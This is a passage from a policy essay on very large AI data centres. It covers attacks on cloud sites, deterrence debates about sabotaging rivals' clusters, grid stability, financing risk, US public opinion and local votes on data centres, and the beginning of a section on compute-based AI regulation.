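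The objections to procedure would apply equally to a steel company that negotiated in private, ran equipment before it had a permit or sued a small township for exclusionary zoning. Higher bills, exhaust and noise would remain if a cluster changed hands or were used to forecast the weather. When Anthropic became the tenant of Colossus 1, the change did not by itself help people who lived nearby. These harms are therefore, in the strict sense, concerns about clusters themselves, but a large factory can cause most of them too.

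## Do very large sites create security and financial risks?

A cluster's neighbours bear most of its noise and exhaust, but other risks reach people far away. A gigawatt campus holds tens of billions of dollars' worth of equipment at a site anyone can find on a satellite image. Its demand for electricity can change faster than power plants can respond, and its owners often borrow to build it. These risks could come from the size of the site or from the total amount of building.

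### Attacks on data centres

On 1 March 2026, the day after the US and Israel went to war with Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates. Another drone landed near an Amazon site in Bahrain and damaged it, according to Fortune's *Iran’s revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026). The Uptime Institute, which studies data-centre reliability, counts the strikes as the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscale cloud provider (Tom’s Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*).

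Amazon divides each cloud region into "availability zones", separate groups of data centres that are supposed to fail independently. Two of the three zones in the UAE went offline. Kahn (2026) reported in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* that the outages affected banks and payment services.

In September, Amazon announced that it could not recover data held only in one of the UAE zones, and its Bahrain region was still effectively offline (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). Haranas describes damage to several zones in Bahrain, but Amazon had named only one damaged site there in March, so later strikes may have caused more damage. Iran claimed in July to have destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain with cruise missiles, but TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) reported this only as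 a claim.

These were ordinary cloud sites, not frontier clusters, and Iran does not seem to have chosen them for their size. Its state media said that the Bahrain site supported US military and intelligence operations, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026), which argues that frontier sites would be more tempting targets because so much value sits in one facility. Disabling the cooling system or the transformers can take a whole cluster offline without destroying the chips. Reinforced buildings and air defences are expensive and may not stop repeated swarms of cheap drones.

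The attacks have already made one very large project look riskier. The UAE plans a 5 GW complex near Abu Dhabi, and OpenAI had agreed to take a fifth of it. By mid-September, OpenAI still hadn't signed a lease, according to MSN's *The Gulf’s AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* (2026).

Dispersing compute would help, but only if the sites were far apart. As CircleID's *AWS Says Iran Strikes Caused Permanent Customer Data Loss* emphasises, customers who relied on several zones in one region discovered that the same attack could reach more than one of them. Most customers recovered by using backups or moving their data to other regions. A developer can protect a trained model in the same way, because a copy costs little to store. But a spare gigawatt of chips would cost as much as the first. If the developer trained on 23 equal sites instead of one, each successful strike would remove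 about 4% of its compute, but it would have to guard all the sites, and a spy would have more places to steal the model from.

### Threatening a rival's clusters

*Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025 by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that it is useful that rivals can attack each other's clusters. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time.

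Hendrycks and colleagues define superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that had it alone might develop weapons that nobody could counter, or might lose control of the AI. Either outcome would threaten its rivals' survival, and they could not rely on a promise of peaceful use. They would therefore try to sabotage the project before it succeeded, first by covertly interfering with training runs and, if that failed, by physically attacking data centres. A state that expected this would have less reason to try for sole control. Hendrycks and colleagues call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

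MAIM depends on clusters being large and exposed. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) points out that frontier data centres are too big and give off too much heat to be easily built underground. The original proposal recommends building them in remote areas, where a strike would kill fewer civilians. Hendrycks and Khoja also advise states not to harden data centres in ways that a rival could see as a drastic escalation.

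In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of the US research organisation RAND doubts that the threat is credible. He argues that neither the US nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. But the number of targets an attacker needs to hit depends on its aim. Ending a rival's AI research might take hundreds of strikes, while interrupting one record-breaking training run might take only one if the run was on a single campus.

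Even a credible threat of sabotage might not deter anyone. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr argue in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025) that a state loses its programme whether it stops voluntarily or a rival sabotages it, so it may as well continue. This overstates the case slightly, because a state that stops voluntarily still has its data centres and can use them for other work. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would be useful even against a determined rival, because the rival would have to spend money on protection instead of research.

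A state would also have to know when to strike. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, Arnold (2025) notes that spies and satellites can track chips and buildings much more easily than they can detect better algorithms. The US might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service and mistake it for a bid for superintelligence. It might also miss a real breakthrough that needed few new chips.

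Hendrycks and Khoja respond that any race to superintelligence would create these dangers, and that MAIM would reduce them through talks, inspections and graduated warnings. They add that a threat can work without a precise trigger, as US threats to retaliate for major cyberattacks seem to. But retaliation follows an attack that has already happened, while MAIM requires a government to judge that something is about to happen, which makes a mistake much more likely.

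Better security could make the problem worse. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if frontier projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, the only threat left would be a ballistic missile attack.

Mazarr instead wants the US and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and wants the US to hide, disperse and harden its own. He argues that nuclear peace rested on each side's ability to survive a first strike and retaliate, not on a standing threat to strike first. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also favours a more resilient AI industry. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends a more conventional kind of deterrence, in which the US would commit to responses such as sanctions if another state attacked its AI infrastructure or stole its models.

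The two sides therefore disagree about whether dispersal would make war less likely, in large part because they expect AI to develop differently. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, unevenly across fields, so no single moment would justify a war. If so, exposed clusters mainly give nervous governments something to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja think that AI systems doing research on their own could carry one state far ahead within months or years. In that case, rivals that could no longer sabotage a dispersed project might consider a full preventive war.

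### Sudden changes in power demand

The chips in a training run often wait for data at the same time, and they use much less power while waiting. Meta reported that when the chips training Llama 3 all paused, for example to save progress, the data centre's power use could change by tens of megawatts almost instantly. That run used about 16,000 chips, and the largest sites now have many times more.

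Suppose a site uses 1,000 MW for computing, and this falls by 40% during each pause. Every few seconds, demand would drop by 400 MW, about the output of a medium-sized gas plant, and then recover. Grid operators have to match supply to demand continuously, and most power plants can't change their output that quickly.

*Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (2025), by engineers from Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, explains that the frequency of the swings also matters. Grids and generator shafts have natural frequencies, and repeated swings at one of those frequencies can build up and damage equipment. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid, investigated a similar oscillation in January 2019. A faulty sensor made a Florida power plant's output swing by about 200 MW roughly every four seconds, and operators detected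 the effects as far away as New England. No data centre was involved, but the swings were smaller than those in the example above.

A site can also disconnect from the grid. In July 2024, a fault on a power line in northern Virginia caused six brief voltage dips in less than 90 seconds. Protective equipment at about 60 data centres switched them to backup power, suddenly removing 1,500 MW of demand from the grid. Voltage and frequency rose, though not to dangerous levels. ERCOT, which runs the separate and smaller Texas grid, has calculated that it could lose about 2,600 MW of demand at once before frequency rose too far. Stargate's Abilene site alone can draw around 1,000 MW, including cooling.

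NERC responded in 2025 with an alert recommending that utilities collect better data on large loads and study their behaviour before connecting them. ERCOT proposed requiring large electronic loads to stay connected through short voltage dips. A Texas law passed that year requires new customers of 75 MW or more to let the grid operator cut their power in an emergency, which helps in a shortage but doesn't prevent swings in demand that happen within a second.

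Operators can smooth the swings in power demand with batteries or by limiting how fast the chips change their power use. They can also run useless calculations on idle chips, which keeps demand steady but wastes electricity.

Dispersal reduces the swings only if the sites do separate work. If ten 100 MW sites each swing by 40 MW at unrelated times, they partly cancel out, and the typical combined swing is

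40 × √10 ≈ 126 MW,

instead of 400 MW. But ten sites training one model would still tend to pause together. In Epoch AI's 23-site design, the pauses would come at close to the rhythm of the 2019 oscillation, though they would be short enough for batteries to cover. The Virginia incident is also a warning against relying on dispersal, since dozens of separate data centres dropped out together because their equipment reacted to the same fault in the same way.

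The consequences of a power failure will also grow as governments use AI for more of their work. The American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) warns that interruptions inside data centres could spread to other critical systems.

### Borrowed money

Hyperscalers used to pay for most of their data centres out of profits, but they now borrow heavily as well. The Bank of England estimates that their AI-related bond issues will more than double in 2026 to over $305 billion, about 8% of all bonds from investment-grade companies (Morningstar, *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat*, 2026).

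The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" in the *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November. The committee warned that this makes stress in one area more likely to spread to another.

Anthropic's long cloud contracts illustrate circular financing because the suppliers also own shares in Anthropic. If Anthropic ran short of money, the suppliers could lose a customer while their shares in it lost value, and they would still owe whatever they had borrowed to build its data centres.

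The financing is opaque partly because bonds are only some of what these companies may have to pay. Adding leases, purchase commitments, guarantees and backup facilities brings the hyperscalers' potential exposure to slightly more than $4 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026). Much of that money would buy buildings, chips and electricity that the companies could use, so the total is not a forecast of losses.

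Losses can spread beyond the people who chose to invest. Suppose investors put up $10 billion for a $40 billion campus and borrow the rest. Its only tenant then fails, and the campus sells for $24 billion. The investors lose everything, and the lenders lose $6 billion. If the lenders include pension funds and insurers, some of that loss falls on people who never chose to invest in the campus. A bank with losses may lend less to unrelated businesses. A fund that bought the debt with borrowed money may have to sell other assets quickly, which lowers their price for everyone else holding them. Builders and equipment makers would also lose work as companies cancelled new sites.

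The Bank thinks AI investment may already be pushing up real interest rates around the world by increasing demand for capital. If so, people with new mortgages are paying slightly more because of data centres, even if every AI company repays its debts.

The Bank of England found that AI investment had supported global growth, that recent market stress had spread little and that the UK financial system had been resilient, and it did not predict a crash. In its *Financial Stability Report* (2025), the Bank expected about half of AI infrastructure spending over the following five years to come from outside finance, mostly debt, which leaves the other half to come from the companies' own cash. The largest hyperscalers have big profits from other businesses, so developers and specialist cloud companies with smaller profits are more likely to get into trouble first.

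Spreading an investment over several smaller sites would protect lenders from losing all of it in a local disaster. If a single campus has a 5% chance of a ruinous fire or attack, its lenders have a 5% chance of losing the whole investment. If the same money pays for ten distant sites, each with an independent 5% risk, the expected loss is the same, but the chance of losing all ten is negligible. A small site may also be easier to rent out again, because more companies can afford it. SpaceX quickly found a tenant for all of Colossus 1, but that was during a chip shortage.

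Dispersal offers much less protection against a fall in demand for AI, which would reduce the value of all ten sites together. Telecoms companies ran into this problem around 2000. They had borrowed heavily to lay fibre-optic cable across much of the world, and many went bankrupt when revenue fell short of their forecasts.

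## What does the public think of large AI data centres, and why?

Local voters can stop a company from building a data centre, and a growing number of voters in the US want to. In polls from 2026, opposition to a nearby data centre ranged from 34% to 75%, so it is hard to tell how many people object, and even harder to tell what they object to.

### How many Americans object?

Gallup (2026) telephoned 1,000 adults between 2 and 18 March and asked whether they would favour or oppose "the construction of a data center in your area to support artificial intelligence". It found 71% against, including 48% strongly against, and 27% in favour. The University of Virginia National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026), published in June, asked more than 3,200 adults nearly the same question and found 65% against. A poll by Heatmap, a climate and energy news site, found 75% against.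 Gizmodo reports that opposition in that poll was at least 69% in every region.

Other pollsters found less opposition. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports that opposition rose from 49% in a survey that ended in March to 61% by the summer. In August the polling company Public First found 46% opposed, according to *Data Centers Are Americans' Least Favored Form of Development* (2026) by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that wants the US to build more data centres. Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026) describes a May survey by the consultancy Milltown Partners in which slightly more people supported a nearby data centre than opposed one.

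The last column below leaves out everyone who was neutral or had no opinion.

| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Sample | For | Against | Against, among those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg | February–March | US adults | 21% | 49% | 70% |
| Gallup | 2–18 March | 1,000 adults | 27% | 71% | 72% |
| Milltown Partners | 10–20 May | 6,872 registered voters | 38% | 34% | 47% |
| UVA | June | about 3,200 adults | about 17% | 65% | 79% |
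| Annenberg | 16 June–19 July | 1,320 adult citizens | 14% | 61% | 81% |
| Public First for ITIF | 8–12 August | 2,007 adults | 26% | 46% | 64% |

Gallup's and Annenberg's results were 22 points apart at almost the same time, probably because the polls offered different answers. Gallup's interviewers read out four options, two for and two against, and very few people volunteered that they had no opinion. Annenberg also let people say that they neither supported nor opposed a data centre, and about 30% did. Among people who took a side, the two results are nearly the same.

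The share of people strongly opposed varies less between questionnaires. It was 48% in Gallup's survey, 45% in UVA's and 44% in Annenberg's summer survey. About another fifth of the public opposes a data centre if they have to choose, but less strongly.

The two lowest polls still show less opposition than the others when neutral answers are left out. Public First asked about "a new data center" in a list of ten kinds of development and did not mention AI, which probably reduced opposition. Milltown's low result is harder to explain. It recruited registered voters from online panels and oversampled five states with current projects, but that should make little difference if it weighted the answers correctly. In the same poll, 49% wanted a moratorium, a temporary legal halt on building, so at least 15% of the sample wanted a halt without opposing a data centre nearby. Presumably some of them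 would accept a nearby data centre once there were better rules.

Many people also haven't thought the matter through. A March survey by Caltech researchers found 35% in favour of a national ban and 45% unsure. Some respondents gave inconsistent answers because they did not realise that a national ban would also stop a data centre in their own county. E&E News reported that in another poll, opposition rose to almost 60% when the question mentioned a $50 increase in costs. The political scientist Christopher Borick told the outlet that when support drops that fast, it was fragile to begin with.

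### A fast change

Polls by different companies are a poor way to measure a trend, but several pollsters have repeated their own questions. The 12-point rise in Annenberg's surveys took about four months and was their largest shift on any AI question. The Pew Research Center asked how people thought data centres affected five things, first in January and again between 20 July and 9 August. *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative* (Kennedy, 2026) reports that the second survey covered 10,548 adults.

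| Data centres are mostly bad for... | January 2026 | August 2026 | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours' quality of life | 30% | 49% | 19 |
| The environment | 39% | 54% | 15 |
| Household energy bills | 38% | 50% | 12 |
| Jobs in the area | 15% | 24% | 9 |
| Local tax revenue | 12% | 21% | 9 |

Opinion got worse on all five subjects, even tax revenue, where the case for data centres is strongest. It is more likely that many people formed a general dislike of data centres and then rated them lower on every subject than that they learned something about each one separately.

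In Virginia the change goes back further. In 2023, 69% of the state's voters said they would be comfortable with a new data centre in their community, but The Spokesman-Review reports a striking drop since then, including in regions far from existing sites.

Opposition to nearby data centres has grown among both parties' voters, but faster among Democrats. In January, 33% of people who had voted for Kamala Harris and 26% of people who had voted for Donald Trump opposed a data centre within three miles of their home. By July the figures were 53% and 33%, according to the Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers* (2026). The gap between the two groups therefore grew from 7 to 20 percentage points in six months.

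Opposition may now differ by age too. In March, Gallup found no meaningful differences by age, income, race or education. But Annenberg's summer survey found 70% opposition among adults under 30 and 57% among those over 64, and Heatmap found 80% among people aged 18 to 34. Gallup's result on income agrees with Holtzman's finding that opposition is not confined to rich neighbourhoods.

Fortune (2026) reports from the Milltown survey that only 8% of opponents live near a data centre, so most are judging something they have read or heard about. The figure does not show that people who live near one are less likely to object. If 8% of all Americans live near a data centre, then those people are exactly as likely to object as anyone else.

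### Is it only the United States?

Public First also surveyed 15 countries in 2026 and found much less support for data centres in the US than elsewhere. Its slides, *The opposition to data centers* (2026), call the opposition "a uniquely American phenomenon at the moment" and cite Democrats as a big part of the reason.

The equipment alone is unlikely to explain why opposition differs between countries, because data centres in Europe and Asia have much the same chips, fans and transformers as those in Ohio. But Americans have seen far more construction than people in most countries, and they have heard more about it. Virginians were also content in 2023, and other countries might turn against data centres once they have as many sites. A single international survey can't show whether they will.

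### The votes of 3 November

On the day of the 2026 midterm elections, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures about data centres. They voted against data centres in 40 of them, according to *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes as Democrats* (Stanciuc, 2026). Other counts differ slightly. *Key Facts About U.S. Data Centers* (Hatfield, 2026) counts at least 38 jurisdictions that voted to limit or ban data centres.

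*Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) describes measures that varied widely. Ohio had 21 measures, and five communities there, including Granville and Piqua, banned data centres outright. Four others banned only those that use more than 25 megawatts. Some of the questions in Illinois and New Jersey were advisory, so their results are not binding. One Wisconsin community decided to require voters' approval for any development costing more than $450 million, which gives voters a say but does not rule such projects out.

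The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra review requirements. Those requirements covered industrial developments in general, so the result is weak evidence that Harwood's voters like data centres.

A vote has some advantages over a poll, because voters live in the place concerned, they have usually heard a local debate, and the result often has consequences. Mahoney reports that 77% of voters overall sided against data centres. That figure is a better measure of opposition than 40 out of 41, because data centres would have lost every vote even if each town had split only 60–40 against them.

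But these were not typical towns. More than half of the measures began as citizen initiatives, so they reached the ballot only where there were enough opponents to put them there. Places that welcome a data centre have little reason to vote on one. The bias may be modest in Ohio, where a statewide Bowling Green State University poll in October found 71% in favour of a temporary ban. Some towns may also have voted for a ban more readily because nobody was proposing to build a data centre there.

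Candidates' victories are even harder to interpret. In Texas, Democrats who had campaigned against data centres won the races for governor and senator. Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, quotes an El Paso organiser who thought rural voters had connected school closures with the billions in tax breaks for data centres. The organiser may be right, but people choose a governor for many reasons.

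Opinion looks most lopsided at public meetings. *Data center developers face mounting resistance in the U.S* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports on an analysis of hundreds of local government meetings in which 90% of the public comments were negative. That is nine critics for every supporter, compared with about 2.6 in Gallup's poll. If people in those towns held the same views as the country, opponents were about three and a half times as likely to speak as supporters. A council that relied only on its public meetings would therefore overestimate the opposition, although opponents do outnumber supporters in most of the polls.

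### Data centres against warehouses, landfills and nuclear plants

People often oppose a new building near them even when they agree that somebody needs it. Americans call this NIMBYism, from "not in my backyard". *The Data Center Backlash is Not About Data Centers* (Cole, 2026) describes an experiment by UVA's National Security Institute that tested whether opposition to data centres is more than NIMBYism.

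The researchers randomly assigned 809 adults to answer questions about one of four facilities: a data centre, a distribution warehouse, a nuclear power plant or a landfill. Participants said how they would feel about having that facility within 10 miles of their home. They also rated how much it would benefit themselves, their neighbourhood, their town, their state and the country, and how opportunistic its builders were, for example whether they would break promises to get what they wanted. Finally, participants wrote down whatever thoughts had come to mind.

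Warehouses were the most welcome and landfills the least. Data centres ranked third, behind nuclear plants. Two other polls also found data centres less welcome than nuclear plants. In Gallup's March poll, 53% of respondents opposed a local nuclear plant, fewer than opposed a data centre. In a poll by the property company Redfin, 53% opposed an AI data centre nearby, more than opposed any other building it asked about (Stan, 2026, *Americans oppose AI data centres more than any building*).

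People's acceptance of a facility was closely related to how much they expected it to benefit their area, and they expected the least local benefit from data centres. Respondents thought data centres benefited the country almost as much as nuclear plants do, but data centres were the only facility whose expected benefits grew with distance from home. One in three people who judged a warehouse mentioned jobs, always favourably. Only 15% of those who judged a data centre mentioned jobs, and a fifth of those were sceptical. Respondents also rated data centre developers the most opportunistic of the four kinds of developer.

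The institute concludes from this that people who judge a data centre are really judging the AI industry. "We think people are channeling that resistance into data centers," the researcher Maura Austin says in Kutner (2026), *UVA study says fears about data centers aren't really about data centers*.

The experiment supports a weaker conclusion. Because it used random assignment, it shows that people react differently to a data centre than to a warehouse. It can't show which difference between the two matters, because they differ in jobs, power use, ownership and purpose. The ratings of the builders don't show this either, because someone who already dislikes data centres will probably think badly of whoever builds them. The clearest result, that people want local benefits and don't expect any, is what ordinary NIMBYism would predict. The groups were also small, with about 200 people judging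 data centres and around six of them sceptical about jobs.

Harvard's Salata Institute also compared four kinds of facility and found much less opposition to data centres. It converted answers into a score from 0, for strong opposition, to 1, for strong support. Warehouses scored 0.61, car factories 0.57, data centres 0.51 and petrochemical plants 0.37. If Gallup's answers were spaced evenly on the same scale, data centres would score about 0.29 and nuclear plants 0.44. The surveys had different samples, dates and wording, and it is hard to say which difference matters most. But both the Harvard and UVA researchers found that people prefer a warehouse to a data centre, though warehouses also bring lorries and noise and take up land.

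### Water and bills, or AI?

When Gallup asked opponents for their reasons in their own words, half mentioned the use of resources, including 18% who named water and 18% who named energy (Jones, 2026, *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*). Pollution was mentioned by 16%, local quality of life by about a fifth, and costs such as higher bills by a similar share. Only 14% gave a negative view of AI as a reason, according to The Washington Times (2026). Supporters mostly talked about the economy, and 55% mentioned jobs.

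UVA's own June survey had similar results. Opponents most often used the words "water", "resources" and "environment", and Republicans and Democrats used much the same words. However, nearly everyone said that several considerations had influenced them, and AI development was one of the five listed.

Electricity prices may affect people's views of data centres less than their answers suggest. In the Harvard survey, 66% expected a data centre to raise prices and 8% expected it to lower them, yet the average view of data centres was neutral. The Salata Institute found that expected effects on local quality of life mattered more.

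People don't always know or give their real reasons. A resident who dislikes AI soon learns that a zoning board will listen to complaints about wells and noise, but probably not to an argument about the future of humanity. A better test than asking people for their reasons is to ask them about the same building with different uses. Public First came close in August when it asked whether the US should build more of several things.

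| Build more of this in America? | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres for online banking, video streaming and photo storage | 42% | 24% |
| Data centres for storing government data | 37% | 26% |
| Offices for a new AI laboratory | 34% | 29% |
| Data centres for training AI models | 31% | 33% |

Support was 11 points lower and opposition 9 points higher when a data centre's purpose was AI training rather than banking and streaming. An ordinary office building for an AI laboratory was also less popular than a banking data centre, although offices use little water and make little noise, so AI itself puts some people off. The comparison between data centres is imperfect because people may assume that a training site is larger and uses more power than one that stores photographs, which is usually true.

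*Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* (2026) reports a June poll of 1,007 likely voters by the AI Policy Institute, which varied the rules for a local data centre but not its purpose. With no AI-specific rules, 57% wanted to keep the data centre out of their community. With safety rules attached, 38% did. Rules about AI don't protect a neighbour's well or lower their electricity bill, so about a third of the opposition in this poll seems to have been about AI. But telling people that a site has no AI-specific rules is likely to worry them, and the institute campaigns for such rules.

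Annenberg's results seem to contradict all this. Opposition to local data centres rose by 12 points, while people's view of AI stayed about the same. In the spring, 42% expected AI to have a negative effect on the country over the next ten years, and in the summer 39% did, a difference that could easily be chance. Among people who use AI a lot, 29% expected a negative effect, compared with 54% of people who never use it, yet the two groups opposed a local data centre at similar rates (60% and 64%).

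Public First, by contrast, reports that people who think AI is bad for society are considerably more opposed to data centres. Both findings can be true, because Annenberg compared people by how much they use AI and Public First by what they think of it. Suppose 75% of people who expect AI to harm the country oppose a local data centre, compared with 52% of everyone else. Given the share of pessimists Annenberg found in each group, opposition would then be 61% overall, 64% among non-users and 59% among heavy users, all within a point of Annenberg's results. Attitudes could therefore have a strong effect on opposition even though it varies little with use.

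Growing pessimism about AI can't have caused the rise over time, because people did not become more pessimistic about AI between the spring and the summer. They may have heard more about water and bills, or they may have begun to apply a worry they already had to data centres, which they had only just learned about. Pew's and Annenberg's figures are consistent with either explanation. A survey that followed the same people for a year, asking what they knew about data centres and what they thought of AI, could distinguish between the two.

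Concerns about resources probably account for more of the opposition than concerns about AI. They rank first in people's own explanations and, according to Public First's slides, when people have to choose between considerations. But concerns about AI account for more of the opposition than the 14% in Gallup's survey suggests.

Pollsters almost never ask about the largest clusters. The exception is Public First's question about training AI models, which doesn't mention the size of the clusters. The 25-megawatt bans in Ohio come closer to measuring opinion on size, since a site the size of New Carlisle uses about forty times as much power, but voters there weren't choosing between a large site and many small ones. The pollsters also didn't ask whether it matters that five companies own most of the world's AI compute. UVA asked about opportunistic developers, but people could distrust a small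 developer as much as Amazon. Pollsters could easily describe the same data centre to everyone in a sample, telling half that it belongs to a technology company and the other half that it belongs to a university or a city. Until someone does this, nobody can say how much of the opposition is about concentration.

### What would buy support?

In its June survey, UVA asked the people who did not support a local data centre how large a one-time tax rebate a technology company would have to fund for every resident before they supported the project. The median answer was $10,000, but 22% would accept only payments above $1 million, which in practice means they would refuse.

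If people meant what they said, $10,000 each would win over about half of the non-supporters. Together with the roughly 17% already in favour, that would bring support to nearly 60% of residents. UVA calculates that this would cost $240 million in a median-sized county.

This offer would cost a developer little for a gigawatt campus in a small place. Saline Township's 2,300 residents would receive $23 million in total, which is about 0.05% of the value of Oracle's $43 billion project there and roughly equal to eight weeks of the tax break. In a county of a million people, the same offer would cost $10 billion, and a developer would look elsewhere.

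People's answers about hypothetical payments are unreliable. Some name a high price because they expect to bargain, and others might take the money and still vote no. A flat payment also compensates some people better than others, because a household beside the turbines gets the same amount as one ten miles away.

The price also rose with income. The median was $10,000 for households earning under $75,000 a year, $25,000 for those earning between $75,000 and $150,000, and $50,000 for those earning more. A poor household needs the money more, so it will accept less for the same noise. Companies that pay for consent will therefore find it cheapest in poor towns, where agreement will be a less reliable sign of how much harm residents expect.

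The UVA National Security Institute wants the data centres built for reasons of national security. Its *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) treats public opinion as a "critical resource" alongside land, water and electricity, and the institute has also run a randomised experiment on which local investments people would most like companies to make. This is a sensible way for a developer to plan, but residents, unlike land, have views about what happens to them, and they can have a right to refuse a data centre as well as terms on which they would accept one.

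### When is opposition a reason not to build?

Suppose 70% of a town opposes a data centre because they expect it to drain their wells. The town council learns from this only that people are worried. A hydrologist can tell it much more about whether the wells will run dry. If the wells are safe, this reason for refusing disappears, however many people believed it. Here the opposition is only evidence of a harm, and the strength of that evidence depends on how much the opponents know.

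People who live near a working data centre know a good deal about its effects, such as fan noise, from experience. Zhang and Siddiki report in *Data centers' neighbors weigh in on how to manage them* that people in northern Virginia, who have lived with data centres for many years, are also resisting new ones and have specific ideas about how to regulate them. Most people in a national survey have no such experience, so the finding that 54% of Americans think data centres are bad for the environment adds very little to measurements of turbine emissions.

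A town can also have a reason to refuse a data centre that would do no measurable harm. If the people of a farming township want it to stay a farming township, they don't have to prove that farms are better than server halls. They have a claim to decide because they will live with the result, so their opposition counts as a reason in its own right, even if some of them are misinformed about the data centre's effect on water.

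The most important limit on this claim is other people's rights. Even a majority wrongs the people it excludes when it votes to keep out cheap housing or a mosque. A technology company has no comparable claim to a particular field. The farmer who wants to sell the field does have an interest, but towns restrict what owners may build all the time. So it is easier to justify keeping out a data centre than keeping out poor families, although the law against exclusionary zoning that Related Digital used in Saline can protect both.

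The people who decide should be roughly the people affected. If Saline's voters had rejected the campus, schools elsewhere in Michigan would have lost tax revenue without having a vote. In Southaven, outsiders bear a harm instead, because exhaust from the turbines can drift into Memphis, in another state. A national majority has even less of a claim over a single site. If a village wants a data centre and can keep the burdens to itself, the dislike of people a thousand miles away is a poor reason to forbid it, unless they object for a reason that would apply anywhere.

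ITIF's president, Daniel Castro, compares data centres to highways and argues that a country can't lead in AI while opposing the infrastructure it needs. He is partly right, because if every town can refuse and does, the country gets no data centres, and governments do sometimes override towns to build a landfill or a power line. But a government can justify overriding a town only by showing that the country needs what is being built. Castro assumes this need, which many opponents dispute. In Public First's poll, slightly more Americans opposed building data centres to train AI than supported it. Even when the need is real, it is a reason to compensate the town well, not proof that the town's objection is mistaken.

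Some opponents would object to a data centre anywhere, because they want to stop the AI itself. Resilience's *Data centers have exposed big tech's trust deficit* (2026) argues that Americans used technology companies' products for twenty years without trusting the companies, and that a data centre was the first thing they could vote on. In Annenberg's survey, 68% said the government had done too little to regulate AI. People who feel that nobody has asked them about AI can reasonably use a vote on a data centre, the only vote they get, to oppose it.

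Voting against a local data centre is a limited way to oppose AI, though, because the company can build elsewhere. Similarly, a town might vote down a dam because it objects to the nerve-gas factory the electricity would run, but the factory still runs if the company builds the dam further upriver. Unless so many towns refuse data centres that companies run out of sites, opponents mostly decide who will live next to one.

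The next town may be less able to fight. Grossmann (2026) writes in *Data center expansion and the AI backlash* that powerful people tend to shift harms onto those who lack the power to object, and that this is an old obstacle to better regulation. A council or company that counts only the objections it hears will treat a quiet town as willing. Southaven was quiet when the first turbines arrived because nobody had told its residents about them.

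Public opinion should also be treated with care because it changes quickly. In 2023 a company could have cited the 69% of Virginians who would be comfortable with a data centre nearby as public consent for buildings that will stand for decades. Opponents can now cite the polls of 2026. Both are weaker evidence of consent than a vote by the people who would live near a particular site, held after they have seen the plans and before construction starts.

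## How does regulating compute work, and where does it fail?

A town can vote on whether to allow a cluster, but it has little say over what the company trains there. Governments concerned about the AI models have mostly based legal duties on the amount of compute used in training. The European Union does this for general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The United States had a similar rule, with a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, from October 2023 to January 2025.

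### Why regulators chose compute

Compute is one of the few relevant numbers available before a model is trained, because the developer has to decide how many chips to use before training starts. A regulator would ideally measure how dangerous the model is, but nobody can test a model before it exists or know how many people will use it until after its release.

Compute is easier to control than data or algorithms. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) summarises the argument for this, which Girish Sastry and colleagues, among others, made in 2024. Large training runs are detectable because they need buildings full of machines and a lot of power. A government can deny people access to chips, but it can't easily stop them from copying an algorithm. Compute can also be counted, so a law can set a numerical limit. There are few suppliers, so a rule that covers Nvidia, TSMC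 and the five hyperscalers covers most of the world's AI compute.

The cost of compute keeps small developers, such as university departments, out of scope. If an H100 costs $2 an hour to rent and runs at 40% of its peak speed, a training run at the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold takes about 7 million chip-hours and costs $14 million. A run at the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold costs $140 million.

### The EU's two lines

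The EU's AI Act puts some duties on providers of all general-purpose models and more on providers of the most capable ones. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model probably counts as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ FLOP to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. But a model that forecasts the weather or plays chess is not general-purpose, even at 10²⁴ FLOP, because it can do only a narrow range of tasks.

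Above 10²⁵ FLOP, the law presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", meaning that it could do serious harm across the EU. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, but the 10²⁵ line stayed where it was. The amended text, which Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out with the changes marked, requires the developer of such a model to:

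- notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the line, or of learning that it will;
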